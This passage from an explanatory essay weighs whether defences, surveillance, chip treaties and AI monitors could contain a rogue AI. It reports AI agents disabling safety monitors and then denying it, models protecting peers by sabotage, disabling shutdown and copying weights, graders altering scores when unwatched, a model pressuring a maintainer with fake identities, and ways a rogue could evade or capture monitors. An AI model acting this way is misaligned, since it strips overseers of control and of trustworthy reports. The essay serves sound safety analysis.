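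How much this narrows the AI's options depends on how accurate its simulations are. It might need very few tests for well-understood problems, but errors in the simulation could matter a lot for something as complicated as a new organism spreading through a population. An AI that needed one decisive strike would have to be sure of the result.

Physical limits, such as the need for a laboratory, restrict persuasion and politics less than they restrict weapons development. An AI that advises officials all day can test and improve its ways of influencing them as part of its normal job. Physical limits are therefore a stronger reply to Yudkowsky's stories about exotic weapons than to Kokotajlo's account, in which the AI gets its weapons by gaining people's trust.

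### A world that already has human-level AI

Some AI safety researchers think MIRI's comparisons leave out the period between AIs about as capable as skilled people and much stronger ones. If that period lasts several years, defenders could use AI during it to repair software, study attacks and watch other AIs, so a superintelligence would arrive in a world better defended than today's. One of these critics estimates, as a personal judgement, that three such years would make a takeover about a third as likely.

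MIRI's researchers expect AI to pass through the range of human ability quickly. They point to the board game Go, where AI took less than a year to go from never having beaten a professional to beating the best of them. Their critics reply that AI took much longer to cross the human range in chess, mathematics and programming. These times vary too much between skills to show how long AI would take to cross the range in general ability.

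Yudkowsky argues that extra years would not remove the central difficulty. He compares AI to a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn down the city that raised it. Whether it grows up in a day or a decade, its keepers have to rely on lessons they learned when it was too weak to destroy them. Suppose 24 things change as it grows up. The keepers might see early signs of 12 and foresee another six by careful thought, but they would discover the remaining six only when the dragon is fully grown.

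A critic replied that people often take things safely into new conditions. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, despite the countless differences between them. To show that a method will fail, Yudkowsky has to say which difference would break it. One answer is that a misaligned AI may be trying to hide the difference. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that very smart AIs might realise they are misaligned and conceal it until they no longer need to. Their good behaviour while weak would then be poor evidence of how they will behave later.

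Yudkowsky and his critic were arguing about methods for keeping AI safe, but the same reasoning applies to society's defences. Practice against human-level AI should be most useful for defences that do not depend on outthinking the attacker. An inspector who has never been fooled by a human could still be fooled by a superintelligence. But an air filter cannot be deceived and catches the same particles whoever releases them, so the years spent installing filters would not be wasted. A cleverer attacker might still find a way around them.

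Kokotajlo and his colleagues want to create such a period deliberately. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by his organisation, the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries would pause in the mid-2030s at AIs about as capable as the greatest human experts. Those AIs would work in heavily guarded datacentres, monitored by AIs from other companies and countries, while people looked for signs of trouble. The plan does not assume that the AIs are aligned, but its supporters say that none of these controls would hold a true superintelligence.

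Kokotajlo's team thinks that good defences could contain human-level AI, and Buterin, like them, wants to slow down the most advanced systems. But a pause might not last long. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that millions of expert-level AIs would produce a superintelligence within a few years, whatever the plan's aims. The plan would ban rapid, automated AI research to prevent this. According to 80,000 Hours, its authors give it or something like it only a 5–20% chance, and Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Governments could choose to give defenders years of human-level AI, but defenders cannot count on it.

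### The request for a rival scenario

Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027* in which the defence wins. He suggested that it describe the defences people could start building now, when events begin to differ from the original, and why the misaligned AIs then fail to take over. Buterin could have events diverge at any point, including before the AIs had won their leaders' trust. Kokotajlo predicted that Buterin would run into problems. For example, he thought nobody would be able to build the trustworthy AI advisers until 2028, and by then OpenBrain and Agent-5 might already be undermining anyone who tried.

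The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies this test to proposals in general. It asks people to write down what happens next and check that everyone in the story is following their own incentives. If nobody can write a plausible story in which a policy solves the hard problems, the group considers that a big red flag. Through this exercise, the group found that its own plan had the United States and China agreeing to a pause before anyone had the technology to verify it, so it added a crash programme to develop that technology. The group also warns that a detailed story can make its author overconfident, and that being able to write one does not show that a policy is good.

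At least one person, shanzson, has taken up the challenge. In *shanzson AI 2027 timeline*, household robots and military drones kill people in 2028, and American regulators respond with strict rules. A struggling AI company then secretly creates a pandemic to damage its competitors and profit from the medicines. China agrees to a pause in 2029 in exchange for drugs and vaccines. One reader said that the story became implausible in early 2028. A misaligned AI that wanted power would have good reason to make safe robots until it expected to win, since killing people in their homes would get it shut down. In any case, visible accidents and a treaty save humanity in this story, so the defences never have to beat an AI that is trying to take over.

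*AI 2027* also has a happier "slowdown" ending, in which OpenBrain slows down at the critical moment to make its AI's reasoning readable. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) describes this ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles" and the race ending as the only realistic one of the two. Kokotajlo does not recommend the slowdown ending, and told Rodriguez that it was a "terrifying path". In the future he prefers, described in *AI 2040*, people avoid a contest with a rogue AI by delaying superintelligence until they know how to align it.

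None of these is the story he asked for. That supports his view, but only weakly, since few people seem to have tried to write one. The most promising version would probably diverge from *AI 2027* early, while several companies still had comparable AIs and before officials depended on one of them.

Its author would have to explain why governments paid for defences before an attack showed they were needed. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky doubts that this usually happens. He asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced delusions when the delusions first appeared. He adds that even COVID-19 did not lead governments to shut down laboratory research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Both are fair examples of neglect, but in both cases people lacked the cheap and capable AI labour that Buterin expects to do most of the work.

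## The view that containment works only with sweeping surveillance or force

Some people expect ordinary defences to fail against a rogue AI but think humanity could still win if it were willing to monitor nearly everyone or forcibly stop anyone who tried to build a dangerous AI. Most democracies could not lawfully do either today.

### The measures Byrnes thinks would be left

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2022) imagines good and bad AGIs in the same world. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Byrnes thinks powerful good AGIs would often fail to stop the bad ones, because attacking can be easier than defending, defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act. In some cases, the only adequate defence would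 be to prevent the bad AGI from existing.

Trust is an especially awkward problem, because the caution that protects people from their own AI would also slow their response to a rogue one. Suppose a good AI reports that a rogue has copied itself into hospital computers in 30 countries, and asks permission to break in and wipe them. Its overseers would have good reason to hesitate, because a rogue AI might make the same request.

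Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He sees only extreme measures left:

- People could forcibly prevent anyone from creating an AGI.
- They could entrust the defence to friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning that people could not correct them or switch them off.
- After an AGI had caused a catastrophe, they could build a massive system of defence against all AGIs.

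He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of these, though some may be technically possible. Sufficiently powerful safe AGIs are hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use AGIs aggressively, and the measures could be disastrous if carried out imperfectly. An AGI that nobody can correct could act without waiting for permission, but if its goals were slightly wrong, it would itself be a rogue AI. A defence built after a catastrophe would come too late if the catastrophe left people unable to build anything.

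Seth Herd, another writer on AI safety, describes a similar choice in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* He supposes that the first AGIs take orders from their owners. Unless somebody uses one to stop others from building their own, he thinks, AGIs will spread and soon be able to improve themselves. Whoever attacked first would then probably win, by hiding while their AGI rapidly became more intelligent and better armed, so even owners who wanted peace would have reason to fear waiting. Herd expects the first groups with an AGI to foresee this and probably try to stop the spread, even at great risk.

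Herd concludes that the only workable long-term strategies are probably to keep AGI from spreading or to have a benevolent group take over. His argument depends heavily on the premise that the first attacker wins, which Barak and Buterin dispute. If first strikes usually failed, many owners could have AGIs without anyone needing to take over. Herd accepts that defences could help against early AGI, but he expects them to add only months or years of safety before much stronger AI defeats them.

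### Defenders who have to obey the law

A defensive AI that follows its owners' instructions also has to stay within the law, because its owners are liable for what it does. A rogue AI has no such limits. As Barten and Martin point out, it can spread to any server it can break into, manipulate people, and hire helpers with stolen money. They compare the legal forms that a defensive AI might take:

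| Form of defensive AI | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Private security company | Protect its clients' systems | It has few legal powers outside them |
| Police | Act against lawbreakers | It must wait for a crime and stay on its own territory |
| Army | Act against foreign threats | It usually cannot act against citizens, and could start a war |
| Security service | Operate in secret, perhaps outside local law | Other countries could retaliate if they found out |
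| Sovereign, which runs a government or closely advises its leader | Anything the constitution permits | Voters might not accept it |

An AI police force would be little use against an AI like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, which gains most of its power through lobbying and good advice. Such an AI might not break a law until nobody could stop it. Its owner might also refuse to let the police shut it down, either because the owner did not believe it was dangerous or because the owner wanted it to take over.

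Defenders have legal advantages too. They can openly use money, staff and communication networks, and the authorities will cooperate with them. Barten and Martin do not claim to know which side's advantages are greater. Governments could give defensive AI more freedom, but that might endanger people or make their lives worse.

Governments can change laws quickly in an emergency, so legal limits probably hamper defenders most before the alarm is raised, when they are trying to detect a rogue AI and keep it away from computers and factories. Monitoring has to happen then too, while most people still see no reason for it.

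### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known argument for monitoring a whole population is mainly about dangerous people rather than rogue AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

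He asks what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard might have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet, but others would eventually have made the same discovery. Governments could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world. People would have destroyed cities until the authorities imposed harsh punishments and constant surveillance, or until society collapsed. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew that in advance.

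The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
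- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

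He does not think milder measures would generally be enough. Secrecy only delays the spread of a dangerous idea, because other people can rediscover it. Controlling materials works only if they are scarce. The threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die, and he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from mass destruction. In a population of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people.

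Reducing the number of willing attackers would lower the risk only slightly. A new weapon might let one person kill anywhere from a million people to all eight billion, a range of about 13 doublings. If the weapon's power is equally likely to fall anywhere among those doublings, halving the number of willing attackers offsets only one of them, which cuts the risk by about 8%. Bostrom roughly estimates the reduction at 5% or 10%.

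He concludes that a general defence needs two things the world now lacks. States would have to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. Some form of global governance would also have to make every state do this, since a single country that refused could become a refuge for attackers. Under the hypothesis, one superpower could impose the system on everyone else in an emergency.

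### Monitoring everyone

Bostrom illustrates this with a device called a "freedom tag", an Orwellian name he says is intentional. Everyone wears one around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI interprets the video and sound in real time and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers for abuse.

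Bostrom does not estimate what monitoring everyone would cost. He says that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world economic output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might save money overall because it would prevent so much ordinary crime.

The cost would depend partly on how often the AI raised a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly flagged each person once a year and an officer took five minutes to check each case. The stations would get about 22 million false alarms a day, which would keep roughly 230,000 officers busy for an eight-hour shift. If it wrongly flagged each person once a week, the stations would need about 12 million officers. Ordinary cooking and cleaning can look a lot like preparing chemicals, so keeping false alarms rare might be hard.

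Bostrom argues that governments might act too late if they wait for a clear threat before building such a system. It would take many years to build, and a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. They could build it in advance and leave most of it switched off, but he concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could start using. One safeguard would be to require several independent groups to approve its use. He also argues that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis. He does not recommend building the system, because his analysis leaves out most of the arguments against it.

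Freedom tags would be poorly suited to containing a rogue AI. They could expose people who assembled equipment for it, and perhaps engineers secretly building a forbidden AI, since the cameras could see their screens. But they would not show the AI copying itself between servers or detect factories run entirely by robots. They would also reveal little about officials who followed an AI's advice without breaking any laws. The system would intrude on everyone's daily life and still leave much of the AI's activity unobserved. It would also depend on another AI to interpret the recordings, and the rogue AI might subvert it.

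### The ruling against Baltimore's surveillance planes

American courts have considered a much milder system. In 2020 the Baltimore police department hired a company to photograph the city from planes once a second during the day. In good weather the planes covered about 90% of the city for around 12 hours a day. People and vehicles appeared only as dots, but analysts could follow them to and from the scene of a crime and compare their routes with footage from street cameras and records from licence-plate readers. The company kept the pictures for 45 days.

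Community activists sued, and in June 2021 a federal appeals court ruled for them by eight votes to seven in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*. The police argued that a dot does not identify anybody. The majority replied that a record of movements over many days can reveal who somebody is, since people usually start and end the day at home, and can also reveal a lot about their private lives. The judges therefore held that using the records was a search, and that doing so without a warrant violated the American constitution's Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

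The city had already ended the programme. The ruling is binding in only five states, and the narrow vote suggests another court might decide differently. But freedom tags would be far harder to defend under the same reasoning, because they would record faces, voices and the insides of homes.

Courts might be more likely to allow a monitoring fleet if it looked for factories and kept no record of people's movements. In 1986 the Supreme Court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant. But a fleet that could spot a hidden factory could probably also follow a car, so the law would need to limit what the fleet recorded and how long anyone could keep the pictures.

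### Whether a safer world needs less watching

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin connects his objection to universal surveillance with the security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety look threatening to others. A country that let a rival's sensors cover its territory would expose its army and industry, but refusing would make it look as if it had something to hide.

Bostrom's answer is stronger global governance, or a superpower that can impose the system. But he shares some of Buterin's distrust of concentrated power, and warns that a harmful ideology or special interest that captured a world government might keep power permanently. The two differ more over whether the world can be made safe in some other way.

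The answer may vary from one technology to another. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) uses "recipe for ruin" to mean cheap, simple instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. Whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on what protections already exist. A germ that would devastate one population might not harm another that is already immune, and missiles are less dangerous if a working shield already exists. This favours Buterin's approach of protecting people in advance.

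But Nielsen thinks some recipes could be "dominant", meaning extremely difficult to defend against, no matter what else people had built. He finds an easily made replicator a plausible example. The only protection might be to stop anyone from developing it. Buterin's air filters and Bostrom's policing could therefore each be the right response to different dangers.

Nielsen is very reluctant to accept freedom tags. In an earlier essay, *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he asks whether people could design surveillance that detects catastrophic threats while leaving them at least as free as they are now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", though he means very strong guarantees rather than a mathematical proof. He sees room for improvement because most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight and seldom divide the work among groups with different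 motives. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and America's National Security Agency seem to have done with their huge stores of personal data.

He does not yet offer a design. The record of these organisations is only weakly reassuring, because they answer to courts, and companies that abuse customers' data can lose business. A worldwide system without competitors might face much less pressure to behave well, and a rogue AI that took it over would face no such pressure.

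Better alignment would not remove the case for monitoring, because an obedient AI could help its owner do terrible things. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether people or the AI itself held that power. He thinks alignment research can speed up the development of dangerous abilities, because techniques for making AI obedient also make it a better product. He would rather people strengthened governance and defences outside the AI companies. He is as worried as Bostrom about dangerous inventions, but his advice is closer to Buterin's.

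### Preventing the rogue AI from existing

Those who want to prevent dangerous AI could monitor computer chips instead of people. Bostrom says controlling materials works well when few other parts of the economy need them. Advanced AI chips are closer to enriched uranium than to glass in this respect. Few companies can make them, and training a leading model takes thousands of them in buildings that use a lot of electricity.

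MIRI's technical governance team bases its proposal on this difference. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), it calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit many leading models had already exceeded. Members would track AI chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were worth roughly half a million dollars in 2025. People could keep using existing AI that was considered safe.

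The case for prevention is strongest if MIRI is right that no defence would hold against a superintelligence. Inspectors would then have a much easier task than soldiers, because they would be looking for people's buildings and chips before a superintelligence existed to hide them, and would not have to anticipate its weapons. Prevention also avoids Byrnes's problem of trust, since nobody would need to give a powerful AI permission to act.

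Limits on chips alone would not be enough. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a limit that was safe one year might be too high a few years later. The team would therefore also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Enforcing that would mean monitoring researchers and protecting whistleblowers. This would affect far fewer people than freedom tags, but governments would still be policing ideas, and some of the research could be done on an ordinary laptop.

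Countries that refused to join would be a harder problem. Members could deny them chips and impose sanctions, but if a country kept building a large datacentre, members would have to tolerate it or threaten force. Anyone who believes the datacentre could kill everybody will find the threat reasonable, but a government that does not believe this may see it as an excuse for aggression. Russia or China might respond very differently from a small country without nuclear weapons.

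The team believes its agreement would have been technically sufficient if adopted when proposed, but acknowledges that countries lacked the political will. Buterin, who wants a similar treaty, points out that some of the technology for checking compliance would also make computers more secure. He expects armed forces to demand an exemption, which he thinks would leave the most dangerous projects running.

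Prevention and defence would still depend on each other. If a secret project evaded the inspectors, somebody would have to contain the AI it produced. The agreement would make that easier, because most of the world's advanced chips would be in buildings that inspectors were already watching.

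## Whether defenders could trust weaker AI and the networks it runs

Inspectors who tracked every large cluster of AI chips would collect far more data than people could read, as would anyone running pathogen sensors or a monitoring fleet. AI would have to review most of the data and decide what to show a person. If that AI missed or concealed a rogue AI's activity, the monitoring would be of little use.

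Defenders would probably give the job to a weaker AI that they had some reason to trust. They might trust it because it is less capable, has a narrow task, has little access to anything dangerous, was trained separately from the rogue, or is checked by rival systems. Each of these reasons rules out some failures but not others.

### Reasons to trust a weaker AI

People can check a less capable AI more easily because they can follow more of its work, and it should be worse at keeping up a deception for months. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote in the comments on Kokotajlo's post that misaligned AIs would have to stop people from learning how to tell whether an AI is aligned. He thought a superintelligence could probably manage this, but that having to do so might seriously constrain AIs only somewhat smarter than people.

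A weak AI can still be disloyal, and a stronger one may be able to trick it. The security company Gray Swan tests how often an attacker can change a model's behaviour by planting instructions in its prompt. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists success rates from 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An AI that reads sensor data constantly takes in outside material, and a rogue could write some of it. Even at 2.3% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, though defenders might notice some of the failures.

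An AI with a narrow job, such as one of Drexler's translation services, has less reason to interfere with anything else. But defenders may find it cheaper to take a general model and instruct it to do one job. Only the instruction then keeps the job narrow, and the model may misinterpret it or fail to follow it.

An incident at OpenAI shows how this can happen. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol was fixing a testing system on 3 October and had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. It took this instruction as permission to switch off safety alerts meant for the company's security team. OpenAI had already held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying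 the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization".

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November. Gray Swan found that it cheated to get a higher score only 0.8% of the time across 25 test scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, a low cheating rate is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use.

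Restricting access is the most dependable precaution, because it works whatever the AI is trying to do. A model with no connection to a power station cannot switch the station off. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. But an AI that reads sensors must at least be able to raise an alarm, and it could do great harm just by not raising one. Defenders could have a second AI read the same data, but this helps only if the second catches what the first misses.

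### Barriers that fail together

Suppose a rogue AI has to get past three barriers to obtain something dangerous, and each barrier stops 70% of attempts. If the barriers fail independently, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of attempts get past all three. But suppose one compromised AI runs all three barriers, and whatever it misses at the first it also misses at the others. The second and third barriers then add nothing, and about 30% of attempts get through, eleven times as many.

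Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Even a small overlap makes a difference:

| Share of each barrier's failures that all three have in common | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| One tenth | About 5% |
| Half | About 15% |
| All | 30% |

An AI that actively helped the rogue could do more damage than this, because it could also let through attempts that the barriers would otherwise stop.

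The same reasoning applies to methods for making AI safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven of these methods against seven ways they can fail, to see how much the failures overlap. If every method failed under the same conditions, using all seven would protect people no better than using one.

Buying AI from three companies would not make defenders' systems independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Possible reasons include overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs. But any group of forecasters would show some correlation, because a surprising event makes everyone who expected otherwise wrong in the same direction.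 *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that how alike models seem depends on which models and questions one compares, and on how one assumes independent models would behave.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites more direct evidence from studies which found that two models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict for that pair. Defenders would therefore need to test which models fail on the same cases, rather than assume that models from different companies fail independently.

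Models may also pick up traits from one another through training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) got a similar result with ordinary language in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. They told a teacher to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase other texts. Nobody could have found the preference by reading the paraphrases, but training on them made students up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal, even when the texts expressed dislike of it.

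Gisler and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, models passed on misaligned behaviour in the same way as a harmless fondness for cats. This matters to defenders because companies often train models on text that other models wrote. The danger may be limited. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small number of added parameters. Defenders could also train their AI only on data older than the models it has to watch, but it would then know less about recent methods of attack.

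### Whether rival AIs would collude

Rival AIs can check each other only if they are willing to report what they find. Drexler argues that they usually would be, because collusion is "fragile and easily disrupted". He expects collusion to be much harder among many systems with different histories and opposing goals than among a few similar ones. He also expects it to be harder when the systems don't deal with each other repeatedly, can't see most of what the others do, and need every system to join for the plan to succeed.

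Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons to create conditions that make deception harder anyway. Rival proposers and critics give better answers, and any one critic could expose a deception. Developers can also use fixed copies that have no memory of earlier tasks, and give each copy only the information it needs.

Some people worry that superintelligent systems could collude without communicating, since each could work out that others like it exist and would reason the same way. Drexler replies that systems clever enough to do this would also work out that some of the others are unlike them and have the job of catching them, and so would see that colluding was risky.

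His argument concerns systems that answer questions, and it assumes that developers can control what information each one receives. A defensive network would meet fewer of his conditions, because its parts would run continuously, remember earlier events and share data to recognise attacks. A rogue might also need only one part to cooperate, such as the AI that reads a single city's pathogen sensors.

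Adding more AIs helps only if they differ. Suppose a rogue AI needs help from several others, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 27% with three AIs and 88% with 20. But if the 20 are copies of one model and would all make the same choice, the chance is still 10%.

Lukas Finnveden, in his exchange with Kokotajlo, is much more pessimistic than Drexler. He thinks that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and "divide the spoils". He expects them to find some way to communicate. AIs with entirely different histories could still all be misaligned, so diversity might not prevent such a takeover. Abram Demski adds that even if there were thousands of leading companies, they would train their AIs with similar methods and data.

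Tom Davidson asked why the AIs would collude with each other rather than with people. A single faction that sided with humanity could inform on the rest. People can make explicit offers and back them with legal institutions they are committed to upholding. AIs planning a coup would be breaking the law and lying, which makes their promises to each other less believable. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another once they have destroyed the rule of law.

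Whether an AI would inform on a takeover plot depends heavily on what it wants. Suppose three AIs plan a takeover that has a 60% chance of success, and each would get a third of the world's future resources if it succeeded. If they would get nothing when it failed, joining is worth 0.6 × 1/3, or 20% of those resources, to each AI. If one of them thinks people would keep a promise 90% of the time, people would have to offer it more than about 22% of the resources (0.2 / 0.9) to make informing the better choice.

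Finnveden doubts that people would credibly offer anything like that. Even if such an offer would prevent a takeover, he puts the chance that they would make it below 50%. He also considers it a serious loss in itself.

Informing looks far more attractive to an AI with modest wants. If a secure place to run and a fixed budget would fully satisfy it, and both the coup and the deal would provide them, it only has to compare a 60% chance of getting them through the coup with a 90% chance through the deal. Davidson pointed out that a few people could fund an offer of this size without the agreement of all humanity. Finnveden accepted this and suggested that such an AI might be happy with a large bitcoin wallet, but he was worried about AIs that always want more.

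Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thinks no genuine deal with a superintelligence is possible, because people could not enforce it or check that the AI was complying, and the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. Ruthenis adds that any tool the AI gave them for checking would have hidden flaws. This is a strong objection to a deal that relies on the AI's good behaviour for years. It is weaker against a simple reward for information, because the AI could hand over the evidence first and people could check it before giving the reward.

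Checking might be the hardest part. Finnveden thinks that once AIs are capable enough, people probably couldn't judge which ones were misaligned. Davidson imagines plain evidence, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy itself out of its developer's computers, but concedes that AIs might choose only plots that are very complicated to explain. A rogue could also accuse honest AIs to get defenders to switch them off. Davidson's argument is therefore most convincing for AIs not much smarter than people, provided someone sets up the reward before it is needed.

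Developers could also build AIs to report on other AIs. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a bounty for an AI that flags suspicious patterns in another's behaviour. Other AIs could watch for hidden messages without taking part in the work, or disturb the environment to see whether the suspected cooperation continues. They would not have to be right every time, since a reasonable chance of exposure might be enough to deter collusion. But an AI trained on the same data as the AIs it watched might share their faults.

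### How current models treat each other

Existing models have shown some of the behaviour that worries Finnveden. OpenAI said in September 2026 that some AI systems had coordinated, concealed information or bypassed restrictions during testing, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI discloses AI models tried to evade restrictions* (2026).

A team led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song found that models also protect one another without being instructed to. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, the team told eight models from several companies about their past dealings with another model. All eight acted to protect it. They introduced deliberate errors into their work, disabled shutdown processes, and copied the other model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to keep them safe. They did this more often for models that had cooperated with them, at rates of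 up to 99%.

Some of these models were assigned to grade others. Fortune (2026) reports that a grader would sometimes appear to mark accurately when it thought people were watching, then alter the scores when it thought they were not. The researchers do not know why, but in another Fortune article (2026) they suggest that the models may be copying human loyalty or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

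An AI guard is unreliable if it won't report a fault because the report might get another model shut down, even though protecting a model from deletion is very different from plotting a takeover. Defenders might get more honest reports if they retrained faulty models instead of deleting them, though this research did not test that.

One model's behavior can also make others more or less honest. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents into teams of three and gave each agent a coding task that it could not complete honestly, because one of the five tests contradicted the instructions. In one task, the agent had to identify leap years correctly, but the test wrongly counted 1900 as a leap year. A scripted teammate then said it had cheated, said it had reported the problem, or stayed silent.

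The agents cheated 62.9% of the time when the teammate was silent, 66.2% when it admitted cheating, and 55.7% when it had been honest. When the teammate admitted cheating, it added that everyone did the same, and 13.7% of the agents that then cheated also claimed that cheating was normal, compared with 3.4% of those that cheated when it was silent. One compromised AI in a defensive network might therefore make the others less reliable without any secret agreement, though the effect on cheating here was small. Ozer and colleagues told half the teams that a human auditor read their chat, and those teams discussed their tasks against orders twice as much as the others.

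### How a rogue could capture the defences

A rogue AI that broke into a defensive network would gain more by using it than by destroying it. It could erase its traces from the records and use the sensors to track the defenders. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann therefore treat secure computers as a precondition for every other defence they propose in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, showing that AI can already break into other organisations' systems.

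Sabotage from the inside might be harder to recognise. The Korea Times reports that on 6 October 2026 an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI could not say whether its agents had followed instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring. If developers with full access to an AI's records cannot tell these explanations apart, the operators of a sensor network would probably struggle too.

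An AI that designed the defences could also build weaknesses into them. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post imagined air filters that worked against every virus except the one the AI planned to use. Defenders could test for such gaps by feeding false records and harmless samples into the network to see whether it raised an alarm. These drills would catch an AI that was broken or badly designed. They would be less effective against an AI that could recognise a drill, which makes the signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests worrying.

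A rogue AI could also get past the machines by persuading the people in charge of them. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to break into a simulated network and retrieve data. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the model created fake identities and used them to pressure a real person who maintained software on GitHub into approving malicious code. Anthropic found it very difficult to get the model to drop this plan, even after telling it that real people were involved. The company says its newer models are less likely to act this way.

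Someone running a sensor network would face similar pressure. The rogue might ask them, perhaps through an invented colleague, to ignore an alarm or switch off a sensor for repairs. It could also set off false alarms until the staff stopped paying attention. Requiring several people to approve each shutdown would help. If a rogue had a 30% chance of persuading any one official, it would have only a 2.7% chance of persuading three who judged independently. But if all three relied on the same AI for advice, the chance could rise back to 30%, as it did with the barriers.

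Advice is hard to protect because an adviser has to influence people to be useful. Drexler argues that the danger depends on what developers train the adviser to do. An AI rewarded for good results has a reason to manipulate its clients into choosing whatever it expects to work. Developers could instead reward it for accurately predicting the results of each choice, and have it present several options with their benefits, drawbacks and risks. Its reward would then not depend on which option its clients chose. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour AIs that tell people what they like to hear. His design also depends on an honest developer, so it would not protect officials from an adviser that was already working for the rogue.

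### Central and local control

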